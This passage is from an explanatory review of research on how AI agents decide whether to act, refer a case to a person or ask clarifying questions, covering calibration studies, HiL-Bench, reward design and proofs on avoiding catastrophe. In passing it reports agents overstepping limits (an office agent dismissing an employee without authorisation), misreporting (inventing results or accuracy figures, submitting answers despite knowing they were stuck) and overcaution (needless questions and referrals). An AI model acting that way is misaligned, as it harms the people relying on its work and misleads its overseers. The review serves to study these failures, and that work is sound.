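The researchers used records of real decisions, so the right answers were known. The model had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer rated higher. Moral dilemmas about self-driving cars served as an extra check.

Each case takes two turns. For a loan, the model first reads about the applicant and gets a hint from a decision tree, a simple statistical model that sorts cases by their features. The hint might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model gives its reasoning in one sentence and predicts approval or rejection. In the second turn, the researchers show the model its prediction and ask whether to implement it or escalate the case to a human.

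The hint gives the model an accuracy figure, so it doesn't have to guess how reliable its prediction is. The researchers drew a straight line through each model's referral rates at different levels of accuracy, then found the accuracy at which the model would refer half of its cases, which is its implicit threshold. For example, if a model refers 70% of cases when accuracy is 60%, and 30% when accuracy is 90%, its implicit threshold is 75%.

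| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means the line predicts that the model would refer more than half of its cases even if it were always right. Size didn't predict caution. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini could see its referrals fall sharply even with the same prompt.

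The prompt didn't mention costs, so each of these thresholds is wrong only for a company whose costs require a different one. If a wrong action costs $20, as in the shop, GPT-5-mini would tend to act on a case with a 60% chance of success. Acting would have an expected cost of $8, while a referral would cost $4.

The figures are rough because some models' referral rates went up and down as accuracy rose, which a single line through four kinds of decision hides. The gap between 53% and 91% is too wide to dismiss, but the one between 91% and 92% means little. Referral rates also depended on more than accuracy. The six models that faced the moral dilemmas referred between 68% and 100% of them, and the hint made little difference for most of these models.

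### Recovering a model's estimate of its own accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred a model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the hint and measuring how often the model referred cases. Suppose the model with the 75% threshold refers 30% of loan cases without a hint. If it also referred 30% when the hint gave an accuracy of 90%, the researchers infer that its estimate of its own accuracy is 90%. If only 75% of its predictions are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

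Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their average self-estimates of accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but it underrated itself by up to 38 points on loans and overrated itself by up to 27 on toxic comments, so no single correction could fix both errors.

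This method assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy. But a model might also refer more cases because the prompt contains less evidence, and the method would then underestimate the model's confidence. Asking a model directly for a percentage avoids this assumption, although the answer may not match how the model behaves.

Models' estimates of their own accuracy didn't predict their referral thresholds either. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate, 97%, but was among the models that referred decisions most readily. A company therefore has to measure a model's referral threshold and its confidence separately.

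### Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning

The researchers then tried to move the threshold with a prompt. They told the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which puts the best threshold at a 75% chance of being right. They also let the models reason at greater length, with and without that prompt. The table shows how often each model chose the option with the lower expected loss, given the accuracy of predictions for that kind of case.

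| Version | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both changes. More reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate, but it referred fewer cases and so acted too often. GPT-5-mini improved with either change, perhaps because it reasons a little even at its lowest setting. The runs with more reasoning used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so the small differences are uncertain, but the gains of 17 and 22 points from combining the changes are large.

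Stating the costs to a model that can reason is therefore an easy first step. But Qwen still made the costlier choice in about one case in five, even though the prompt included both the costs and the accuracy.

### What fine-tuning taught the model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of the answers it should give. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that included every step of the calculation: read the accuracy from the hint, work out the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. If the hint gives an accuracy of 91% and the cost ratio is 4, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model should act. If the cost ratio is 20, the result is 1.8, so the model should refer the decision.

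The training covered hotels, loans and toxic comments, with six cost ratios from 2 to 50. The researchers left films out of the training to test whether the model could apply the method to a new subject. The model chose correctly in 100% of cases on every subject, including films, except for one wording of the hotel cases, where it scored 98.3%. The researchers trace the shortfall to a case in which acting and referring had the same cost, so neither choice was worse.

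These scores depend on the prompt stating the accuracy. When the researchers removed that hint, the score fell to 84.7% on hotels and 84.0% on loans, the two subjects they tested this way. The model still followed the template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates how well the model decides, because at most of the cost ratios a wrong accuracy estimate can still lead to the right choice. Suppose the true accuracy is 65% and the model invents a figure of 80%. Both figures favour acting at a ratio of 2 and referring at 8, 10, 20 and 50, so the invented figure leads to the wrong choice only at a ratio of 4. When the researchers looked at that ratio alone, the model scored between 48% and 68%, not much better than chance.

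The model had learned to apply a cost rule to a number in its prompt, but not to judge its own reliability on a given case. The number came from the decision tree, so it didn't measure the model's accuracy. A few lines of ordinary code could make the same comparison without error, so the training is mainly useful where costs and accuracies are worded in varied ways that code can't easily parse.

A company could get the missing number from its own records, such as the refund agent's success rate on past damage claims. But a single rate for all claims can't distinguish obvious cases from doubtful ones like the stained dress.

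### Following a threshold without being told the accuracy

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether small open models could abstain from answering factual questions when they estimated that their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. Abstaining resembles a referral, except that nobody receives the case.

Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, when abstention should have increased. The models were reacting to the wording and ignoring the threshold. A tester who saw only the 91% rate might have concluded that the models were weighing the risk.

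Fine-tuning gave mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%, using estimates of the model's own reliability to determine which choice was correct. At an untrained threshold of 30%, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter threshold of 50%. Training on four thresholds fixed this order, so that the model answered more questions at lower thresholds, but it then answered 93% of questions when asked to keep replies to a few words. Qwen2.5-7B did better at an untrained threshold, though in a single training run. The results were much less reliable than with the hints, perhaps partly because Moon trained the choice itself instead of a written calculation.

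Larger models can fail to adjust to the stakes too. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% on a set of very hard exam questions, but it and the other models still answered almost all of them.

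The researchers then had a program apply the rule to each model's stated confidence. This improved every model's score at high penalties, and GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But none of the ten models reached zero, the score for always abstaining, because the confidence figures the program used were too high.

Some models do respond to stated thresholds or costs. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that both the stated threshold and the model's own confidence influenced when Gemma 27B abstained. GPT-5-mini also responded to costs when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked it about escalation in a separate turn and gave it the accuracy. For a restricted agent, it still seems safer to ask the model for a confidence figure and have a program compare it with the threshold.

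That program needs figures corrected against past results from the same kind of work. In Moon's tests, a corrected threshold did well when the correction came from the same questions, but when it came from a different quiz collection, a threshold of 75% did worse than always abstaining. Household robots calibrated in one setting face the same problem in another.

### Can agents predict their own success?

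A prediction about a loan takes one step, but an agent may need dozens to finish a job, and any of them can go wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete about half. Every model overestimated its chances, but its choices to accept or decline were roughly rational given its estimates. The stakes never changed, so the experiment didn't test whether models adjust their decisions to the stakes.

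Experiencing failure helped some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon cut its acceptance rate for contracts to about half, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its rate. Sonnet's profits rose mostly because it accepted fewer contracts, and it got no better at telling which ones it could complete. On longer software repairs, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked.

Models also have trouble judging finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how likely it was that repairs written by the same model had worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the repairs had worked. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs lowered its estimates, but GPT's fell about equally for good and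 bad repairs, so they were no more useful for choosing which repairs a person should check.

Qwen3.5-9B, the model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned, also overestimates its chances of success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked Qwen and the stronger GLM-5.2 to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks before starting. Qwen overestimated by 38 and 41 percentage points, and GLM-5.2 by 13 and 15. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. If Qwen had applied the cost rule perfectly to its 88% estimate, it would have attempted the task even if a failure were eight times as bad as a referral.

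Newer models have replaced most of the eight in the escalation study, so the thresholds it measured are little guide to what a company would find today. The direction of the bias can also change from one version of a model to the next. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their scores on programming tasks by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, but Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points, so a correction fitted to Opus 4.8 would have made Opus 5's estimates worse.

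Current models still tend to overestimate their own performance. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on household tasks in simulated rooms with 42 available actions. Before starting, the models generally predicted that they would complete almost everything. No agent could have foreseen the failures that the researchers introduced on purpose, but even after the task was over, the models overestimated what they had achieved.

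The models' confidence was still useful for ranking their forecasts. In pairs of one right and one wrong forecast, the right one had the higher confidence roughly 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. Adjusting the confidence figures against past results also brought them closer to actual success rates for all eight models. An agent like this could refer its least confident cases to a person, as long as the company sets the cut-off from measured results instead of taking the stated percentages at face value.

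The best threshold can also move during a task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies an agent that can hand over to a more capable but fallible one. Its threshold starts from the same calculation as the refund agent's with a fallible reviewer, and adds

(remaining steps × cost of one step) / cost of a failure.

Suppose the threshold without this addition is 0.75, a failure costs $20, and 20 steps remain at 5 cents each. The remaining steps cost $1, which is 0.05 of the cost of a failure, so the threshold starts at 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.80 and falls to 0.75 by the end. The agent should hand over more readily at the start, when that saves the cost of the remaining steps.

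### Recognising an impossible task and stopping

An agent can recognise a problem and carry on regardless, as the office agent did when it dismissed an employee without authorisation. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running GPT-5.5 on 64 command-line tasks that couldn't be completed as requested, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84.4% of the tasks, but it also declined for the right reason, without making up a result, in only 40.6% of them.

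The researchers left the model unchanged and used a program to search for better prompts and control software. When the search rewarded only correct refusals, the share of impossible tasks handled properly rose from 45.3% to 93.8% on the command-line tasks used in the search. A similar search on retail tasks from τ²-bench brought no improvement on new impossible tasks and cut success on new possible ones from 59.4% to 28.1%. A search that rewarded both correct refusals and completed tasks kept success on the possible ones at 59.4%. Each retail figure comes from one run of 32 tasks, but the drop is large enough to be a warning against training an agent to refer decisions without also testing it on work it should finish.

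Training can also target the agent's confidence estimate itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used reinforcement learning to reward a small agent for confidence that matched how its tasks turned out. In a simulated household, its average calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, partly because it learned how often it failed overall. It also got better at recognising from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but not at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one.

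## Training coding agents by reinforcement to ask when information is missing

Hathidara rewarded an agent for estimating its own chances accurately. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a higher reward, can also train an agent directly to ask for help. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tried this with coding agents at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests. Their agents don't choose from a fixed menu of actions, and they keep working after they get an answer. But like the refund agent with the stained dress, they must decide whether to act on a guess or ask someone who knows.

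### Gaps that appear during the work

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half questions that the agent answers by writing an SQL query for a database. Specialists took tasks that strong models could already solve and planted three to five gaps in each, 1,131 in total. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary fact is missing, as when a question asks for "quick pit stops" without a time limit. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East". The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

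Elfeki and colleagues rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. To check this, they kept a task only if models that couldn't ask passed it no more than 5% of the time and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the missing facts.

An agent can discover most gaps only during the work. For example, it can't know that a database has seven similar rating columns until it opens the database. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks and asked questions without inspecting the databases. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 63% when it had full access.

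The agent asks its questions through a tool that simulates a knowledgeable colleague. A language model in the tool compares each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the missing fact. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question can fill only one gap, and a broad question about the general topic counts as irrelevant. This makes the tool stricter than most real colleagues, who would often give a partial answer to a broad question.

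### Ask-F1

The benchmark scores questions much as a company might score referrals. Question precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap. Gap recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. Their ordinary average is 44%, so using the harmonic mean makes it much harder to score well by asking about everything.

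The formula weights precision and recall equally. An agent with 80% precision and 8% recall would also score 14.5%, although it would ask few questions and deliver the wrong software. Unlike the escalation threshold, Ask-F1 doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### How four models failed

Elfeki and colleagues tested each model with all the facts supplied, then with some missing and the question tool available. Each pass rate below is the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts.

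| Tasks | Model | Passed with all facts | Passed when it had to ask | Gap recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| | GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 23.0% | 38.0% | 28.7% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60.0% | 47.0% | 52.7% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 3% | 25.5% | 69.2% | 35.7% |
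| | GPT-5.4-Pro | 64% | 2% | 30.8% | 60.6% | 37.9% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 7% | 38.2% | 56.6% | 41.6% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 12% | 35.8% | 27.7% | 28.2% |

The drops are steep partly because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. The two GPT models asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task, but the average task had almost four gaps, so they would have failed most tasks even if every question had been perfect. On database tasks, most of the few questions they asked were also irrelevant. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote a query using an economic resilience column that, according to its background notes, did not exist in the database.

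Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, but more than half of them didn't address missing details. Claude's questions were good on database tasks, but on software tasks it averaged 4.7 questions per task and found only about a third of the missing details. Claude also sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The researchers highlight that this happened in 45% of one group of its database failures, in runs where it had no way to ask. With the question tool available, it happened in eight of 20 such failures (40%), so being able to ask made little difference.

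Newer models pass far more of these tasks. In December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard had Muse Wonder 1.0 in first place with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. Those scores appear to be the share of the 300 tasks passed. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 24% of all tasks in the paper but has 38.3% on the leaderboard, so something in the evaluation has probably changed and the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. Within the leaderboard, the top model passes about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6. The leaderboard gives no Ask-F1 scores, so it doesn't show how many needless questions the new models ask.

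### A reward for relevant questions

Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 tasks of one type and tested it on 30 new tasks of each type. They did this once for databases and once for software. Ask-F1 arrives only at the end of a task, which gives a model little guidance about any single question, so they replaced it with a reward in two parts:

- Each question earns 0.3 if it targets a gap, and loses 0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats one the agent has already resolved.
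- At the end, the agent earns the share of gaps it found, so three gaps out of four earn 0.75.

The first part favours asking even when a question will probably miss. If a question has a probability p of being relevant, its expected reward is

0.3p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.4p − 0.1,

which is positive whenever p is above 25%. The final reward lowers the bar further. In a task with four gaps, each new one adds 0.25 at the end, so a relevant question is worth 0.55 in total, and asking pays if p is above about 15%.

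This reward can rank agents in the opposite order from Ask-F1. Suppose one agent asks 12 questions and finds all four gaps. It earns 1.2 for the relevant questions, loses 0.8 for the others and gains 1 for coverage, a total of 1.4. A second agent asks two questions, both relevant, and earns 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The second agent scores higher on Ask-F1, with 67% against 50%. The reward's order is defensible, since only the first agent can pass the task, but the training rewarded asking more than the benchmark's own measure does.

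The final reward is also set to zero if the agent finds no gaps, which the researchers say prevents the model from learning never to ask. This condition has no effect, because the share of gaps found is already zero in that case. Instead, the reward the agent misses by not asking discourages it from staying silent. No part of the reward depends on whether the finished software or query works.

Scale AI's edition of the paper, *HiL Bench*, charts the results:

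| New tasks | Measure | Before training | Trained on the other type | Trained on the same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Software | Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |

After training on tasks of the same type, the pass rate rose from 11% to 24% on database tasks and from 1% to 7% on software tasks. Each type had 30 test tasks, so the rise on software means about two more tasks solved.

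### Whether the model learned judgement

Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to "detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it", and they regard the transfer between task types as the strongest evidence. Their conclusion is reasonable, because Qwen's precision rose along with its recall. If Qwen had only learned to ask more questions at random, its precision would have stayed flat or fallen, so it evidently got better at choosing what to ask about.

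But judgement also includes knowing when not to ask anything, and HiL-Bench can't test that because every task contains at least three gaps. A model could do well by asking about the four most doubtful points in every task, without ever deciding whether a question was necessary. Ask-F1 isn't defined for a task without gaps, since recall would be zero divided by zero. The transfer between the two types of task also doesn't rule out a simple habit of asking, which would help in both because they have the same question tool and a similar number of gaps.

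In a later experiment that involved no training, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) gave the coding agents Codex and Claude Code a custom question tool and stronger instructions about when and how to ask. One version told the agent that it would fail if it did not ask. Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7, and its pass rate rose from 7% to 53%. Evidently it could already ask useful questions but had mostly been unwilling to. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, improved only from 3% to 15%. It responded better to a rule against inferring missing facts from the existing code, so its problem was more that it treated such facts as already settled. Both systems use much stronger models than Qwen3 32B, so these results don't show what Qwen learned, but they do show that greater willingness to ask can be enough for a large gain on HiL-Bench.

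The missing test would be easy to run, because Scale AI has a version of every task with all the facts supplied. A model with good judgement should ask almost no questions on those versions. The result would matter a great deal to a company whose cases are mostly routine. In the refund agent's month, 850 of the 1,000 requests needed no referral, and an agent that had learned to refer something every time would waste $3,400 on those alone.

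### Scoring answers against a confidence target

HiL-Bench's training reward scores the questions an agent asks, but not the guesses it makes instead of asking. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that scores guesses. The prompt states a confidence target t, and the model earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

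Let q be the model's probability of being right. Answering has an expected score of

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q > t. To score highest, a model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the target.

With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper's example gives a penalty of 2, but that matches a target of 67%.) At 80% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is −0.2, so it should abstain. This is the escalation threshold in different units, with abstaining scoring 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scoring 4 points less.

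Under this rule, an agent loses points for a wrong guess and misses a point it could have earned when it says "I don't know" needlessly, so the rule would work on a mixture of tasks with and without missing information. Most tests don't use anything like it. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it.

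The rule can fail when a model overlooks a possible meaning of a request, which matters for HiL-Bench's ambiguous tasks. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, a model that thinks only of mobiles may be very confident and wrong. Kalai and colleagues note that such hidden context falls outside their framework. A penalty for errors gives the model a reason to look for other meanings, but if it still misses the intended one, the confidence it compares with the target can be too high.

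### Why training ignored the target

Simply training on this score didn't work at first. Explicit Risk Thresholding drew a new target for each training question and put it in the prompt, but the trained model abstained equally often whatever the target was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this to a step in GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

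Suppose the model answers wrongly in two of four samples and abstains in the other two. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns 0. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 for the wrong answers and +1 for the abstentions. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer earns −9. The average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are again −1 and +1. The division removes the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. The same happens whenever a group of samples contains only two distinct rewards, and most groups in training contained one or two.

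He and colleagues left out the division. Large penalties could then have dominated training, so they also scaled down all the rewards for high targets, gradually scaling them down more as training went on. This doesn't change which choice is best, because every reward for a given target is multiplied by the same positive number.

Raising the target accuracy from 10% to 90% led a 4-billion-parameter model to abstain on about 49% of questions instead of 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target but still fell short of 90%. The shortfall was worst on obscure facts. On one set of factual questions, even the larger, 30-billion-parameter model missed its targets by an average of 37 percentage points.

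There are simpler ways to train abstention. TruthRL uses a fixed penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold at 50%, so a company that needs a different threshold would have to retrain the model. RLCR trains the model to give a confidence figure with each answer, which a program then compares with the target. In the tests by He and colleagues, RLCR scored better overall with the small model but worse with the large one. Its confidence figures came only in steps of 10 percentage points, so targets of 82% and 88% gave the same result. RLCR still has an advantage for a restricted agent, because the log records how confident the agent was.

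### Always asking and never asking

An agent trained to ask questions can learn to ask every time or never. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) studied how an agent chooses between asking and answering in conversations about shopping, where a customer might ask the size of "that jacket" in a room full of jackets. The agent gets a reward of 1 for identifying the right item, loses 1 for identifying the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question it asks. In about two-thirds of the original training conversations, it doesn't need to ask a question.

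Suppose that every remaining conversation has two possible items and one question settles which is right. An agent that never asks guesses correctly half the time in those conversations, and its average reward across all conversations is 0.67. An agent that always asks a question averages 0.90, and one that asks only when necessary averages 0.97. Because the last two averages are so close, training only weakly discourages unnecessary questions. If the penalty for a question were 0.5, the three averages would be 0.67, 0.50 and 0.83, and never asking would become the more rewarding shortcut.

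Imitating an expert's choices doesn't solve the problem, because it teaches the model to treat a needless question and a wrong answer as equally serious mistakes. Khebour and Krishnaswamy instead kept the language model fixed and had it write one question and one answer at each turn. They used reinforcement learning to train a small add-on to choose between the two. Their method asked the right number of questions more consistently than two standard reinforcement-learning methods did.

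*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) measures what HiL-Bench leaves out, and both extremes appear in its results. Its main test is a set of questions about financial tables, and only about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. The reward scores the final answer and how informative the user's reply was. It also adds 0.3 if the model asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous, and subtracts 0.3 if the model fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one.

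| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Free to choose, no training | 33% | 41% | 0.481 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Reinforcement learning as well | 87% | 26% | 0.795 |

The last row is good evidence that the model used judgement, because it asked for clarification far more often when a question was ambiguous. But if 16% of the questions were ambiguous, roughly six in ten of its requests were unnecessary. Computing the reward also requires someone to label every training question as ambiguous or clear.

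A model that never asks questions can stay that way because reinforcement learning learns only from what the model tries. If none of its sampled attempts includes a question, training has no evidence that asking would have helped. The bonus for asking about ambiguous questions addresses this by directly penalising the model for not asking. When the researchers removed the bonus, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous questions.

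Other reward schemes differ in how they treat silence. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), an agent loses 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for an off-target question, and gains between 0.8 and 1 for a targeted one. While information is missing, even a poor question therefore scores better than an early answer. *PACT* (2026), which trains robots to assist people, rewards correct silence. The robot gains 1 for rightly staying silent and 1 − c for asking a necessary question, where c is the penalty for asking. It loses 1 for missing a necessary question and c for asking a needless one. If s is the probability that a question is necessary, the expected reward is s − c for asking and 1 − 2s for silence, so the robot should ask when s is above (1 + c)/3. With a penalty of 0.1, that threshold is about 37%. HiL-Bench's training reward gives nothing for silence, so an agent has no comparable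 reason to refrain from asking.

### A price for each request

Penalizing an agent for each question discourages it from asking too often, and this doesn't require labeled examples. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out the best policy for an agent that can either search for a missing fact or ask a busy person. The agent should ask after a set number of failed searches, and that number rises with the penalty. In one example, it should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the penalty is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

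In *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3 Flash did the work, and a small separate controller decided at certain moments whether to get advice from a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The controller received a reward of 1 for a solved task, minus a penalty for each consultation. On repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Flash solved 18% alone and Pro solved 62%. The controller's results depended heavily on the size of the penalty.

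| Price setting | Consultations per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.78 | 48.0% |
| 0.35 | 2.03 | 34.0% |
| 0.50 | 1.55 | 29.3% |

The researchers used the first policy's training runs to calculate the two policies with higher penalties for asking, rather than training those two separately, so the size of the decline is approximate. If a developer sets the penalty too high, the agent will still ask too little.

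Without the controller, the coordinating model decided when to consult Pro. It did so only 0.41 times per task, mostly in the last third of the work, and solved 29.3% of tasks. Timing mattered as well as frequency, since consulting Pro at random moments, about as often as the controller did at the lowest price, solved only 28%.

In 58% of the tasks that the controller still failed at that price, the main fault was that Flash ignored input such as the advice it had received. The reward had trained only the decision to consult, and Flash had not been trained to use the answer.

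## Proofs about when asking for help is enough

Training an agent to ask for help by penalising it after it has acted wrongly is acceptable only if someone can repair the mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents, such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, that can make irreparable mistakes, which it calls catastrophes. An agent can't learn to avoid catastrophes by trial and error, because an untried action may be excellent or fatal and the agent finds out only by taking it. But it can ask a mentor, a person or trusted system that shows what it would do in the agent's place.

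In each round, the agent sees a situation and either picks one of a fixed set of actions or asks the mentor. The payoff for the round is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Small risks compound, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without a catastrophe.

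Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The goal in most learning theory is easier to meet, because only the average loss per round has to approach zero. A low average can still make catastrophe almost certain over many rounds. For example, an agent with a 1% risk of catastrophe in each of 10,000 rounds has almost no chance of surviving them all.

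The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes the payoffs, because in reality people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

### Why occasional questions can fail

The paper proves that, without further assumptions, any agent whose rate of asking for help approaches zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in some environments where the mentor is perfectly safe.

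The proof constructs such an environment. Each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The proof divides this range into many equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other is slightly risky. The safe action follows no pattern from section to section, so an answer about one section doesn't help predict the safe action in another.

For example, an agent might face 10,000 sections over a million rounds and ask 1,000 questions. The questions cover at most a tenth of the sections. In the other 900,000 or so rounds the agent has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. If a wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, the risks add up to about 11, and the agent has roughly a 1 in 75,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

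### The assumptions that make it possible

The positive result is that both the regret and the rate of asking can approach zero if the environment meets three conditions:

- **What is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.** If the agent copies the mentor's action from another situation, the extra risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization. It limits the cost of each mistake. Without it, any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, and they prove that no agent could then succeed in general, even if the mentor's policy were easy to learn.
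- **The mentor follows a fixed policy from a known family that is simple enough to learn.** "Shut down the pump above a certain temperature" has one unknown number, so a few answers nearly settle it. This condition limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and it rules out the 10,000 unrelated sections.
- **No opponent can choose each situation exactly.** An opponent who knew which temperatures the agent had asked about could keep choosing ones in the remaining gap and cause endless mistakes. The proof therefore requires some randomness in the situations. It drops this condition for families of policies that an agent can learn even against such an opponent.

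These conditions are close to those under which an agent can learn when mistakes are harmless. The additions are the mentor and local generalization.

### Acting near a known case and asking elsewhere

The algorithm has two parts. One is a standard learning method that keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In randomly chosen rounds, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and proposes that policy's action.

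The other part decides whether the agent follows the proposal. It keeps a list of situations the agent has asked about, with the mentor's answers. If the list contains a close enough situation in which the mentor took the proposed action, the agent takes that action. Otherwise the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor shows it, and adds the situation and the answer to the list.

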